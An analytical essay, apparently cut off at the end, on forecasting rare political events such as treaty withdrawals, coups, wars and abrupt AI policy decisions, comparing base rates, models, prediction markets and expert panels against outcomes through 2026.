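Past treaty withdrawals give a rough estimate of the chance that a particular country will leave a particular international body next year. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt counted 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, and 1,430 withdrawals, so about 1.9% of memberships ended in withdrawal. If the average membership had lasted 25 years by 2010, which is a guess, the rate is about 0.08% a year.

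A different reference class gives a much higher rate. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas report in a 2026 Good Authority article that countries withdrew from an international organisation in 2% of all country-years since 1914. But this is the chance that a country leaves at least one of its organisations in a given year, and the United States belongs to about 90. Using it for a single membership would overstate the risk many times over.

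A third class contains only countries that have threatened to leave an international organization. Governments carry out about 10% of these threats (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*). Even so, a country that has made a threat is far more likely to leave than one that hasn't.

Narrower classes fit the case better but contain fewer examples. If one of ten similar disputes ended in withdrawal, the observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 45%. A common compromise is to use the broad class to add extra cases. If withdrawals occur in 2% of the broad class, the forecaster can add 50 imaginary cases with one withdrawal to the ten real ones, which gives two withdrawals in 60 cases, or 3.3%. The forecaster chooses the number 50 by judging how closely the broad class resembles the case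 at hand.

When an event has never happened, the observed rate is zero, which is almost always too low. Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. For a treaty that has gone 40 years without losing a member, the rule gives a 1 in 42 chance, or 2.4%, of losing one next year. That is too high for an ordinary treaty. Of 265 multilateral treaties concluded from 1945 to 1949, 37 had lost at least one member by the end of 2004, which implies about a 0.26% chance per year of losing a first member.

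### One exit among thirty members

Suppose a treaty has 30 members and each has a 1% chance of leaving in a given year. That rate is well above the historical average, so it suits a treaty already in dispute. If the members decide independently, the chance that all of them stay is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, and the chance that at least one leaves is 26%. Over ten years, the chance that at least one leaves is 95%.

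Decisions to leave are often linked, which can make it less likely that anyone leaves in a given year but more likely that several leave at once. Suppose that one year in ten is a crisis, in which each member has an 8.2% chance of leaving, and that in other years the chance is 0.2%. Each member's average chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one leaves in a given year falls to 14.5%, because exits bunch together in the crisis years. The chance that five or more leave in the same year rises from about 1 in 86,000 to about 1 in 100.

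With contagion, the first exit happens for its own reasons and then gives each remaining member a 10% chance of following. The chance of at least one exit stays at 26%, but each first exit leads to 2.9 more on average. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the question is about any member leaving or the whole treaty falling apart, because linked exits can make at least one departure less likely and collapse far more likely.

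In Schmidt's data, 572 of the withdrawals were unilateral, meaning that one state left while others remained bound. Of these, 222 were the first from their treaty, so about 60% came after another state had left. Citing earlier work by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, Schmidt says that one exit makes others more likely. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas are more cautious in their 2026 brief, where they say that contagion between countries is not the norm and that clusters tend to come from geopolitical turmoil or from one government leaving several bodies at once. The counts don't show whether one exit causes another, since members may also leave one after another because the treaty has become useless to all of them. A forecaster should expect clusters without assuming that the first exit causes the rest.

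On 7 January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Only six were formal intergovernmental organisations, with a founding treaty and a secretariat. Before then, according to Good Authority, the country had left just 18 such organisations, the first in 1919, and never more than two in a year. At that average rate, if exits were independent, the chance of six or more in one year would be roughly 1 in 40 million. The assumption of independence is clearly wrong here, since one president made all six decisions.

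### What predicts a withdrawal?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. They found no rise in recent years, even though the number of organisations had grown. They built the list mainly from news reports, so they may have missed obscure withdrawals, especially early ones.

A country was more likely to withdraw from an international organisation if its government's policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, or if its power was declining relative to theirs. A declining country has a reason to bargain hard now, because its position will be weaker later. Populist or nationalist governments were not systematically more likely to leave, and neither were members of organisations with tough enforcement. These predictors change slowly, so they are more useful for identifying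 which countries might leave than for predicting the year.

The bargaining motive also complicates the resolution criteria. After a government announces its withdrawal, most organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year in which it can change its mind. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled its withdrawal before the period ended. About half of the countries that leave eventually return. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice and rejoined twice, and its third departure is due to take effect on 31 December 2026. Forecasts of a threat, an announcement, a legal exit and a permanent exit can therefore differ greatly for the same dispute.

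An exit also rarely destroys the organisation, so a forecast of collapse after one exit will usually be wrong. In a study of 532 organisations, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that withdrawals did not generally lead to an organisation's death, although the departure of a founding member could speed it. Withdrawals by economically powerful states even seemed to help organisations survive, often because they led to reform or the state came back.

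### Coups, state failure and armed conflict

Political violence has a much longer record of formal forecasting. The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of academics. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) covers 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, mass killings of ethnic or political groups, collapses of central authority, and sharp moves away from democracy such as military coups. New episodes began in only 1.9% of country-years.

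Because onsets were so rare, Goldstone and colleagues borrowed a method from medicine. They compared 117 onsets with 351 stable cases from the same regions and years, using data from two years before the onset. Four variables were enough to classify about 80% of both groups correctly:

- the type of regime;
- infant mortality;
- armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states;
- state discrimination against a minority.

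Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were more than 30 times higher in partial democracies with bitterly divided factions than in full autocracies. The model correctly identified about 88% of the countries that were about to have coups or other adverse regime changes, and 80% of those heading for civil war.

They then simulated forecasting each year from 1995 to 2004, fitting the model only to earlier data and ranking all eligible countries by risk.

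| Country-years, 1995–2004 | Instability began | Stayed stable | Share with instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 | 7.2% |
| All others | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |

The model ranked countries by risk very well, with instability about 24 times as common in the riskiest fifth as elsewhere. Yet a country in that fifth still had a 93% chance of staying stable in the forecast year. A model's accuracy in a balanced sample is a poor guide to how often its alarms are correct. Among the matched cases, 87% of the riskiest tenth had an onset because the researchers had made onsets a quarter of the sample, but in the year-by-year test the figure was about 11%.

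The same study shows that the model predicts timing poorly. Almost half of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth had an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. Both figures imply a roughly constant hazard rate of 12% to 14% a year, so the risk was about the same in the tenth year as in the first. More recent data barely improved the model's accuracy, which was about 75% with data from four years ahead and only slightly higher one year ahead than two.

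Its ranking has also become less accurate. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model's accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011 don't explain all of the decline. The conditions behind instability seem to change, so forecasters should trust even a well-tested model less as the data it was built on gets older.

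### Why new wars are the hard case

Models of armed conflict appear more accurate than they are because most outbreaks happen where fighting has recently stopped. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, examined monthly data for about 190 countries and counted any month with a death from armed conflict, including terrorism, as a month of conflict. Immediately after a conflict ends, the chance that it restarts is close to 40% a month. This falls to about 0.5% after two quiet years and about 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the last one.

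The forecasts were scored by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen month before an outbreak than to a randomly chosen quiet one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model using only the time since past violence scored 0.92 on all outbreaks but 0.53 on countries that had been at peace for ten years. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) likewise criticizes models built on past patterns of conflict because they can't predict when new conflicts will appear or existing ones will end.

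Mueller and Rauh got better results using newspapers. They used software to sort more than 4 million articles into topics and tracked how much coverage each country received on each topic. Before an outbreak in a long-peaceful country, papers wrote nearly twice as much about terrorism as usual and less about trade and the economy. A model using these topics scored 0.79 on the hard cases, so public news contains some warning.

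A model with an AUC of 0.79 can catch roughly 44% of outbreaks while raising a false alarm in 10% of quiet months. If outbreaks happen in only 0.2% of months, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be followed by an outbreak the next month. Such a model may still be worth having if prevention is cheap, because it can help governments decide where to look.

ViEWS, a conflict early-warning project run from Uppsala and Oslo, has tested models on future events. By September 2020, teams in its first competition had to submit forecasts of how the number of deaths would change between October 2020 and March 2021, both for whole countries and for small areas of Africa. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) report in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that the models beat a simple baseline, and that a combination of all the entries was significantly better than the average entry. The first result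 is more informative, because an average of forecasts tends to beat the typical forecast in it anyway. The paper also reports that even sophisticated models still predict poorly when violence suddenly escalates, spreads to a distant region or subsides.

Part of the difficulty is how researchers train the models. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) points out that a model trained to minimise error is unlikely to predict an onset, because the reward for catching a rare event is too small compared with the risk of a false alarm. If a country has a 1% chance of a war that kills 1,000 people next month and otherwise no deaths, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 10 deaths. That number will be wrong whatever happens, and it is too low to alarm anyone. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* therefore asked teams for a probability for each possible death toll, which lets a forecaster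 report the 1% chance of war directly.

More complex models may narrow the gap. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) attributes the success of simple models to the inertia of conflict, and reports that a neural network called HydraNet consistently beat those models. But a model can beat a history-based one across all cases and still miss most new wars, so its score on long-peaceful countries is more informative.

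### Ukraine and Venezuela

Forecasters disagreed about whether Russia would launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine before it did so on 24 February 2022, despite plenty of public warning. In early December 2021, American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. Between mid-December and late January, the TRIP project at the College of William & Mary asked international relations scholars whether Russia would use more military force against Ukraine within a year. A little over half said yes, about a fifth said no, and the rest didn't know. These shares aren't probabilities, but they suggest that specialists as a group saw the question as open. On 11 February, the White House warned that an attack could begin any day.

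French military intelligence had many of the same facts but drew the opposite conclusion. The head of the French armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that his services had thought Russia had other options and that the cost of conquering Ukraine would be monstrous, as it proved to be.

A rough calculation shows why scepticism was reasonable on public evidence. Suppose that the chance of invasion between two hostile neighbours is 1% a year, that an invader always masses troops first, and that troops also mass in 10% of years without an invasion. One such build-up came in spring 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine and then pulled many of them back. Under these assumptions, a build-up multiplies the odds of invasion by ten, which raises the chance to only 9%. Raising it to 80% would take further evidence that is about 40 times as likely before an invasion as otherwise. The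 United States said it had such evidence from intelligence about Russian plans, but outsiders had to decide whether to believe it, and many remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

The American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026 surprised bettors. The day before, Polymarket contracts that would pay $1 if Maduro left office by the end of January cost under 10 cents, although American warships had been off the coast for months. A price of 8 cents with 29 days left implies about a 0.3% chance of his leaving on any given day. Traders without inside information may have judged the overall risk well, but they had no way to know the date. One miss is little evidence about the market's calibration, but the price gave people in Caracas almost no warning.

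### Do long periods of stability end suddenly?

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out the best-known theory of abrupt policy change, punctuated equilibrium, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In their account, a small group of officials, firms and experts usually controls each area of policy, protected by a favourable public image. Politicians can attend to only a few issues at once, so most areas change slowly. Occasionally critics redefine an issue and take it to a new venue, such as a court or a different congressional committee. The issue then attracts more and more attention, and policy changes quickly. Their leading example is American nuclear power, which had enthusiastic official support in the 1950s and lost it within a few years in the 1970s.

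The main statistical evidence comes from budgets. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues calculated the yearly percentage change in spending for many categories of the US federal budget since the Second World War, and later did the same for other democracies. Most changes were tiny. Medium-sized changes were rarer, and very large ones far more common, than in the normal curve that many small independent policy adjustments would be expected to produce.

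These fat tails make extreme changes much more likely than they would be under a normal curve. With a normal curve, a change more than five standard deviations from the average happens about once in 1.7 million cases. With a Laplace curve, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, it happens about once in 1,200. A forecaster who estimates the chance of a drastic change from ordinary year-to-year movement will put it much too low.

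Budget data are weaker evidence for the theory's account of why the jumps happen. Mixing different programmes can produce fat tails without any sudden breaks. If nine programmes in ten change by about 5% a year and the tenth by about 40%, the combined figures will show a sharp peak and many extremes, even if each programme's changes follow a normal curve. Pooled changes also don't show that pressure builds up during quiet years. If it did, a policy would become more likely to change the longer it had stood still. The same distribution could come from a chance of change that stays constant from year to year, in which case a forecaster could infer from forty quiet years only that this chance is probably low.

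The theory's most useful suggestion about timing is to watch for signs of attention, such as news coverage, hearings, and critics moving an issue to a new venue. Mueller and Rauh's results give this some support, since newspaper topics helped predict new conflicts when past violence could not. But surges in attention are far more common than abrupt policy changes, so forecasters should raise the hazard rate after a surge, then lower it again if nothing happens.

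## How have forecasts of AI policy events turned out?

Governments have made several abrupt decisions about artificial intelligence since 2024, but public forecasts of them are scarce. Some kind of forecast preceded six American decisions between September 2024 and June 2026, but only three of the six had a usable probability for the decision itself. In none of the six was a confident forecast clearly wrong. More often, the decision fell just outside a question's deadline or wording, or nobody had asked about it.

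| Decision | About 90 days before | About 30 days before | Last forecast before it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's governor vetoes an AI safety bill, 29 September 2024 | – | about 50% | 77% | Early probability too low |
| US Senate rejects a freeze on state AI laws, 1 July 2025 | freeze not yet proposed | – | – | Questions opened late |
| California enacts an AI safety law, 29 September 2025 | 47% | – | 52% | Probability too low |
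| President Trump orders legal action against state AI laws, 11 December 2025 | – | – | a prediction without a probability | No probability given |
| President Trump orders a federal review of new AI models, 2 June 2026 | – | 18% | – | Deadline two days too early |
| US government suspends foreign access to two AI models, 12 June 2026 | – | – | 25% by 2028, for a narrower event | Wording excluded it |

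Dashes mark gaps in the dated record. Six cases from one country, two of them decided by the same governor, are far too few to measure calibration.

The veto and the Senate vote left policy unchanged. Both also had a deadline or a legislative timetable, so forecasters knew what to ask. Three of the four decisions that changed policy came from the executive branch without a fixed date. For those three, forecasts got the deadline or the wording wrong, or gave no probability.

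### Two bills on one governor's desk

California's SB 1047 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on an AI model to publish a safety plan and follow it. After the legislature passed it in August 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. If he did neither, it would become law.

Traders on Manifold at first put the chance of a veto near 50%. *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, an online discussion, began with the objection that California vetoes only about 15% of bills. Others replied that ordinary bills were the wrong comparison. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, had denounced the bill, which was very unusual for a state measure. Seven Democratic legislators had voted against it and more had not voted. Several participants also thought Newsom wanted to be president and would avoid offending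 large technology companies. One put the chance of a veto at 80% and another at 60%.

Later in September, Manifold's market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77% chance of a veto, 17% of a signature, and 6% of the bill becoming law without a signature. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. A forecaster who had stayed at 15% for a veto would have had a Brier score of 0.72, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.05 for 77%. Moving from 15% to 77% requires evidence about 19 times as likely to appear if Newsom was going to veto the bill as if it was going to become law. Much of that evidence was public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" weeks earlier, and KQED, a Californian broadcaster, describes a month of heavy lobbying on both sides.

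The prices reflected more than traders' beliefs. The trader who put the chance at 60% called their position largely an emotional hedge, a bet on an outcome they feared so that they would at least win some money if it happened. They would have bet much less without that motive.

The traders' reasons are harder to check than their probabilities. Newsom's veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how people would use them. Mowshowitz considers that a pretext and attributes the veto to industry lobbying, concern for the industry or presidential ambition. If so, the traders' reasons were correct as well as their forecast, but nobody outside the governor's office can confirm that.

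The same decision could also have resolved differently on different sites. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* would have resolved as yes if Newsom had let the deadline pass. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* was about whether the state would enact the bill before October, and its rule, as copied on Manifold, required the governor's signature. The 6% chance of law without a signature therefore counted as yes on one question and no on the other. Traders seem to have overlooked this, because the copied question stood at 23%, the sum of that 6% and the 17% chance of a signature.

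In 2025 the legislature sent Newsom a milder bill, SB 53, and he signed it on 29 September. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* was at 51% early in the year, 47% around June and 52% shortly before the signing. The price barely moved while the bill was written, amended and passed, so traders had evidently stopped paying attention. Only 13 people had traded the question by then, whereas 519 people traded $554,000 on Polymarket Explorer's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*. A 52% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

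### One freeze, four definitions

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision 40 days later, so no forecaster could have given a probability of its removal 90 days ahead.

Most people first expected the proposed 10-year freeze on state AI laws to violate the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of budget reconciliation bills (Mowshowitz, *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, 2025). For a while it then looked as if the freeze might pass. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote it so that states enforcing AI laws would lose federal broadband money, and the Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, accepted that version (Mintz, *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium*, 2025). On 29 June, Cruz and Senator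 Marsha Blackburn agreed to cut the freeze to five years and aim it at state laws that "disproportionately" burden AI (Consumer Federation of America, *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers*, 2025). Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

The lopsided vote makes the outcome look more certain than it was. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* describes several weeks of negotiation before the vote, and senators often join the winning side once the result is clear. Giving the freeze a 30% chance on 29 June would have been defensible.

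By then the four public questions on the freeze were no longer about the same thing. The table shows how each would have resolved if the five-year version had become law.

| Question | What counted | The five-year version |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open | Senate passage of a freeze of any length, including one tied to federal money | Yes |
| Metaculus | A freeze of five years or more, signed into law | Yes, at the minimum length |
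| Manifold, ten-year freeze | A ban, or a penalty so severe that no state would regulate | No or void, depending on the money at stake |
| Manifold, freeze by 14 July | The House's ten-year ban, signed into law | Unclear |

Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) opened on 6 June and had the clearest rule, which explicitly covered both a shorter freeze and a funding condition. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) opened only on 30 June, the day before the vote.

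The creator of Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) had to keep revising the resolution rule while people were trading. On 16 June the creator said that a penalty amounting to a de facto ban would count as yes and one that merely discouraged regulation would count as no. On 27 June the creator added that a penalty of $500 million or less per state would mean no and $40 billion might mean yes, which left the range between them undecided. The creator would probably void the market if the result was ambiguous enough. On Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), a trader asked whether the current version would count, and others could only guess.

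During those two weeks, a price of 20% on one of these questions could have meant that the Senate would probably reject the freeze, or that it would probably pass a version that didn't meet the question's criteria. Averaging the four prices would have combined forecasts of different events. The results didn't reveal this problem, because all four questions resolved no after the 99-to-1 vote. The last figures on Good Judgment Open (3%) and Metaculus (0.1%) seem to date from after the vote, so they can't be used to judge how well either crowd forecast it.

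The freeze's supporters then tried another route, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. About two months earlier, the *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, had predicted that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. The report counts this prediction as half fulfilled in *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* Counting the first part as fulfilled is fair, though an order to sue states is weaker than a ban. The prediction didn't include a probability, so nobody can score it. All four questions had been about legislation, so a forecaster who correctly expected Congress to reject the freeze could still have been surprised by the order.

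### The order that came two days late

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), this alarmed federal officials and led a White House that had opposed regulation to change course. Trump held back a first draft order that gave the government up to 90 days to examine an advanced model before release, then signed a version with 30 days on 2 June.

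Polymarket traders bet on whether Trump would order a federal review of AI releases by 31 May. Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by May 31?* (2026), from a site that tracks Polymarket prices, records a price of 18 cents on 5 May. Polymarket Explorer's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by May 31?* shows 11% at another point that month. The order came two days after the deadline.

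The traders' forecast would hardly have changed if the deadline had been two days later. At a constant hazard rate, an 18% chance by 31 May implies about 20% by 2 June. But assuming that the order counted as a review, the 18% forecast for the earlier date gets an excellent score of 0.03, while a 20% forecast for the later date would get a poor score of 0.64.

It is debatable whether the order counted. Polymarket's rules excluded non-binding statements and reviews done only for government purchasing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, notes that companies may choose whether to take part, and that several had already been submitting models for federal testing. A trader could reasonably argue either that the order created a formal review or that a review companies can decline is not one the president has ordered. A version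 of the market with a 31 July deadline traded at 59 cents, according to Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by July 31?*, which gives no date for the price. If the price is from after 2 June, traders were unsure that the order had settled the question, but if it is from before, they had expected the order later than May.

### The expert panel and the directive

The largest standing panel that forecasts AI policy is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer questions every month. The institute also surveys superforecasters and the general public.

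Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

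Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because the question was about initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models. A slightly broader question, on whether one of these governments would restrict access to an AI model at all, would have resolved yes almost at once. A 25% chance by 2028 is only 1% to 1.5% a month.

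That doesn't make the panel wrong, since forecasters can only answer the question as written. Some of their written reasoning held up well. Those who expected a late restriction argued that governments usually regulate how a model is deployed and used, and rarely stop its release. The June directive was a restriction on deployment and use. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and to enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that were to take effect in August 2026. They were right that governments were close to acting but wrong about the form. A broader question about government action would have produced a more useful forecast for a company or ministry planning ahead.

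The same survey suggests that regulation doesn't require a disaster first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, though medians of separate questions combine only roughly. The panel put the chance of a restriction on releases by 2030 at 50%, so most of the scenarios in which it expected regulation don't involve a catastrophe. This fits what happened in spring 2026, when a company's warning about its own model was enough to prompt the review order.

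Expert panels' forecasts can also be misinterpreted. In an early LEAP survey, the institute asked what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It then reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid, and the rest moderate, would answer 25% for rapid without thinking that rapid progress had a 25% chance. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out, according to the updates to *Introducing LEAP*.

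### Decisions nobody asked about

Several of the most abrupt AI decisions of late 2026 seem to have had no public forecast. China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. Governments at a UN conference agreed in November to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. In December the press reported that the US National Security Agency had asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research. It is hard to rule out a small market on Manifold, where any user can open one, but no forecast of these events was prominent enough to help anyone prepare.

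Forecasters could most easily have covered the UN decision, since the conference was on the calendar. Chinese regulations come with less notice. The NSA request depended on labs having found cryptographic weaknesses that few outsiders knew about, so writing a question on it would have required guessing a secret. A long list of standing questions could have covered the UN decision and the Chinese regulation, but probably not the NSA request.

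The broad questions that do exist attract little money. Orrery lists a Polymarket contract on whether the United States would enact an AI safety bill in 2025, which resolved as no. Its successor, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, fell 7 points to 23 cents in a day when the recorded volume was $151.51. At that volume, a single trader can move the price.

Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, and that their resolution criteria often mislead people who rely on them. He expects AI forecasters to solve both problems because anyone can ask them any question cheaply. That would help with events like the UN decision, but someone would still have to think of the event and define it. An AI system given the Polymarket question in May would also have faced the same deadline and the same doubt about voluntary reviews.

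### Forecasts of AI itself

Forecasts of what AI can do are much easier to score than forecasts of what governments will do about it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd scored forecasts of capabilities, revenue and some economic effects, but none about laws, regulations or treaties, so the ranking of forecasters may not apply to policy.

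Forecasters underestimated AI's technical progress by a wide margin. Most expected AI to handle software tasks of about three hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it reached that length in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

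These forecasts provide few independent tests because one trend, faster progress since 2024, explains most of the misses. Forecasters would have done well or badly on nearly every question depending on whether they expected the faster pace to continue or the older pace to return. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, and five were Todd's own formal predictions.

The scoring matters for policy mainly because of timing. A new model's abilities prompted the June 2026 review order within two months. If governments respond to capabilities, forecasters who expect those capabilities too late will tend to expect the responses too late. The LEAP panel's 1% to 1.5% a month may be an example, but it is only one case, and superforecasters' late predictions on mathematics benchmarks are weak evidence of how well they predict a president's decisions.

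## Which lessons carry over to sudden AI regulation or a treaty breakdown?

The methods for combining forecasts can also be applied to AI policy, but most of the data that made them useful in elections is missing. Polls can't show what a president will decide, the relevant betting markets are tiny, and too few cases have been resolved to show who forecasts them well. Forecasters can still make predictions, but they must rely more on knowledge of how laws pass and treaties end.

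### The lessons one by one

Averaging forecasts carries over, because a linear pool's Brier score is never worse than the average score of its sources, whatever the event. This holds only if all the sources forecast the same thing, and on AI policy they often don't. Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, a page that copies play-money prices from Manifold, lists a 49% chance that the United States will require a licence to develop frontier models (the most capable ones) by 2028. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) stood at 10%, from 18 forecasters, for a formal veto over the deployment of such models before 2028. A licence requirement would come close to a veto, so the two figures can hardly both be right. Using their average of about 30% protects a planner from picking the worse one, but finding out why they differ would be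 more useful.

Shared errors limit the value of pooling forecasts even more for sudden AI regulation or a treaty breakdown than for elections. In elections, forecasters can estimate from hundreds of past races how often sources are wrong together. When one president makes the decision, everyone outside the White House is guessing at the same intention from the same public statements. If the president changes course in private, all the outside forecasts are wrong at once, and a tenth forecast adds almost nothing to the first nine. One source with separate access to information, such as a committee aide, adds more than several extra outsiders.

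The lessons about markets carry over only in part. Markets did best when a lot of money was trading and after officials had begun to count votes. Contracts on AI laws rarely attract much money. A site that republishes Polymarket's data lists $96,465 of trading by 597 people on the exchange's contract on a US AI safety law by the end of 2026. *Prediction Markets A New Frontier*, from the National Conference of State Legislatures, puts total trading on Kalshi and Polymarket in 2025 at about $44 billion, or roughly 450,000 times as much. Another copy of the contract's page shows a price of 28% when total trading stood at $98,173. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* shows a price of 9% by early June 2026, after less than $1,500 of further trading. Prices should become more accurate in a bill's late stages, such as floor votes and the wait for a signature, but an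 executive directive with no date has no late stage that outsiders can see.

The status-quo prior transfers best to legislation, where it is even stronger. Referendum forecasters might expect a swing of a few points towards the status quo, but in Congress the status quo holds unless a bill gets past both chambers and the president. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, a tally from a bill-tracking site, counts 113,248 bills and resolutions introduced in the eight Congresses from 2009 to 2024, of which 2,539, or 2.2%, were completed. The prior is much weaker for executive action, because one person can change policy in an afternoon.

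Weighting forecasters by past accuracy mostly fails here. Suppose a sweeping AI law has a 10% chance of passing each year, and one forecaster says 10% every year while another says 1%. The second scores better in every year without a law, and there is a 59% chance that no law passes in five years. Weights based on the short records available in AI policy will therefore tend to favor people who understate the risk. It is still sensible to choose forecasters who have a good record on hundreds of ordinary questions, but after that equal weights are hard to beat.

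The usual form of extremizing fails for rare events because it pushes forecasts away from 50%, which lowers the forecast even when the evidence points towards the event. It makes sense to push forecasts away from the base rate instead, but only to the extent that the sources draw on different information.

### What replaces polls when a few officials decide

In a legislature, the nearest substitute for a poll is a vote count, which has the advantage that the voters are few and have public records. In *The new battle for Congress*, Lotz (2026) counted 54 Democratic senators and 254 Democratic House members after the 2026 midterms, with some races still open. Alaska's result later raised the Senate count to at least 55. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats therefore need up to 5 Republican senators to pass an ordinary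 bill, and up to 12, plus about 35 House Republicans, to override a veto.

Congressional leaders seldom schedule a vote they expect to lose, so scheduling one also signals that they think they have the votes. *Number of CRA bills by stage in the legislative process, 1996−2024* (Hay and Perez, 2025) tracks resolutions under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a federal agency's rule.

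| Stage | Resolutions |
|---|---|
| Introduced | 461 |
| Got a vote in at least one chamber | 70 |
| Passed one chamber | 61 |
| Passed both chambers | 37 |
| Became law | 20 |
| Vetoed | 17 |

A resolution had an 8% chance of reaching the president when a member introduced it, and a 61% chance once one chamber had passed it. Ordinary bills should pass the second chamber less often, since these resolutions need only a simple majority in the Senate.

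The last two rows show how much officials' positions can matter. Presidents signed 20 resolutions and vetoed 17, a nearly even split, but they signed those that cancelled a predecessor's rules and vetoed those aimed at their own. A forecaster who knew whose rule was at stake could have predicted nearly all of these decisions. Stated positions are less reliable. Governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave international organisations, and President Trump, after long opposing AI regulation, ordered a review of new models in June 2026.

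Surveys of insiders are the third substitute. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views each time. The 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy who took part grew more sceptical of most legal measures over three rounds in early 2025. RAND concluded that comprehensive federal action against catastrophic AI risks was unlikely in the near term, and this held for the following 18 months. But "unlikely" is not a numerical probability, and participants whose views converge over the rounds count as fewer independent sources than their number suggests. Few of them decide policy themselves, so an anonymous survey of committee staff would reach people closer to the decision.

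### Does public opinion predict AI laws?

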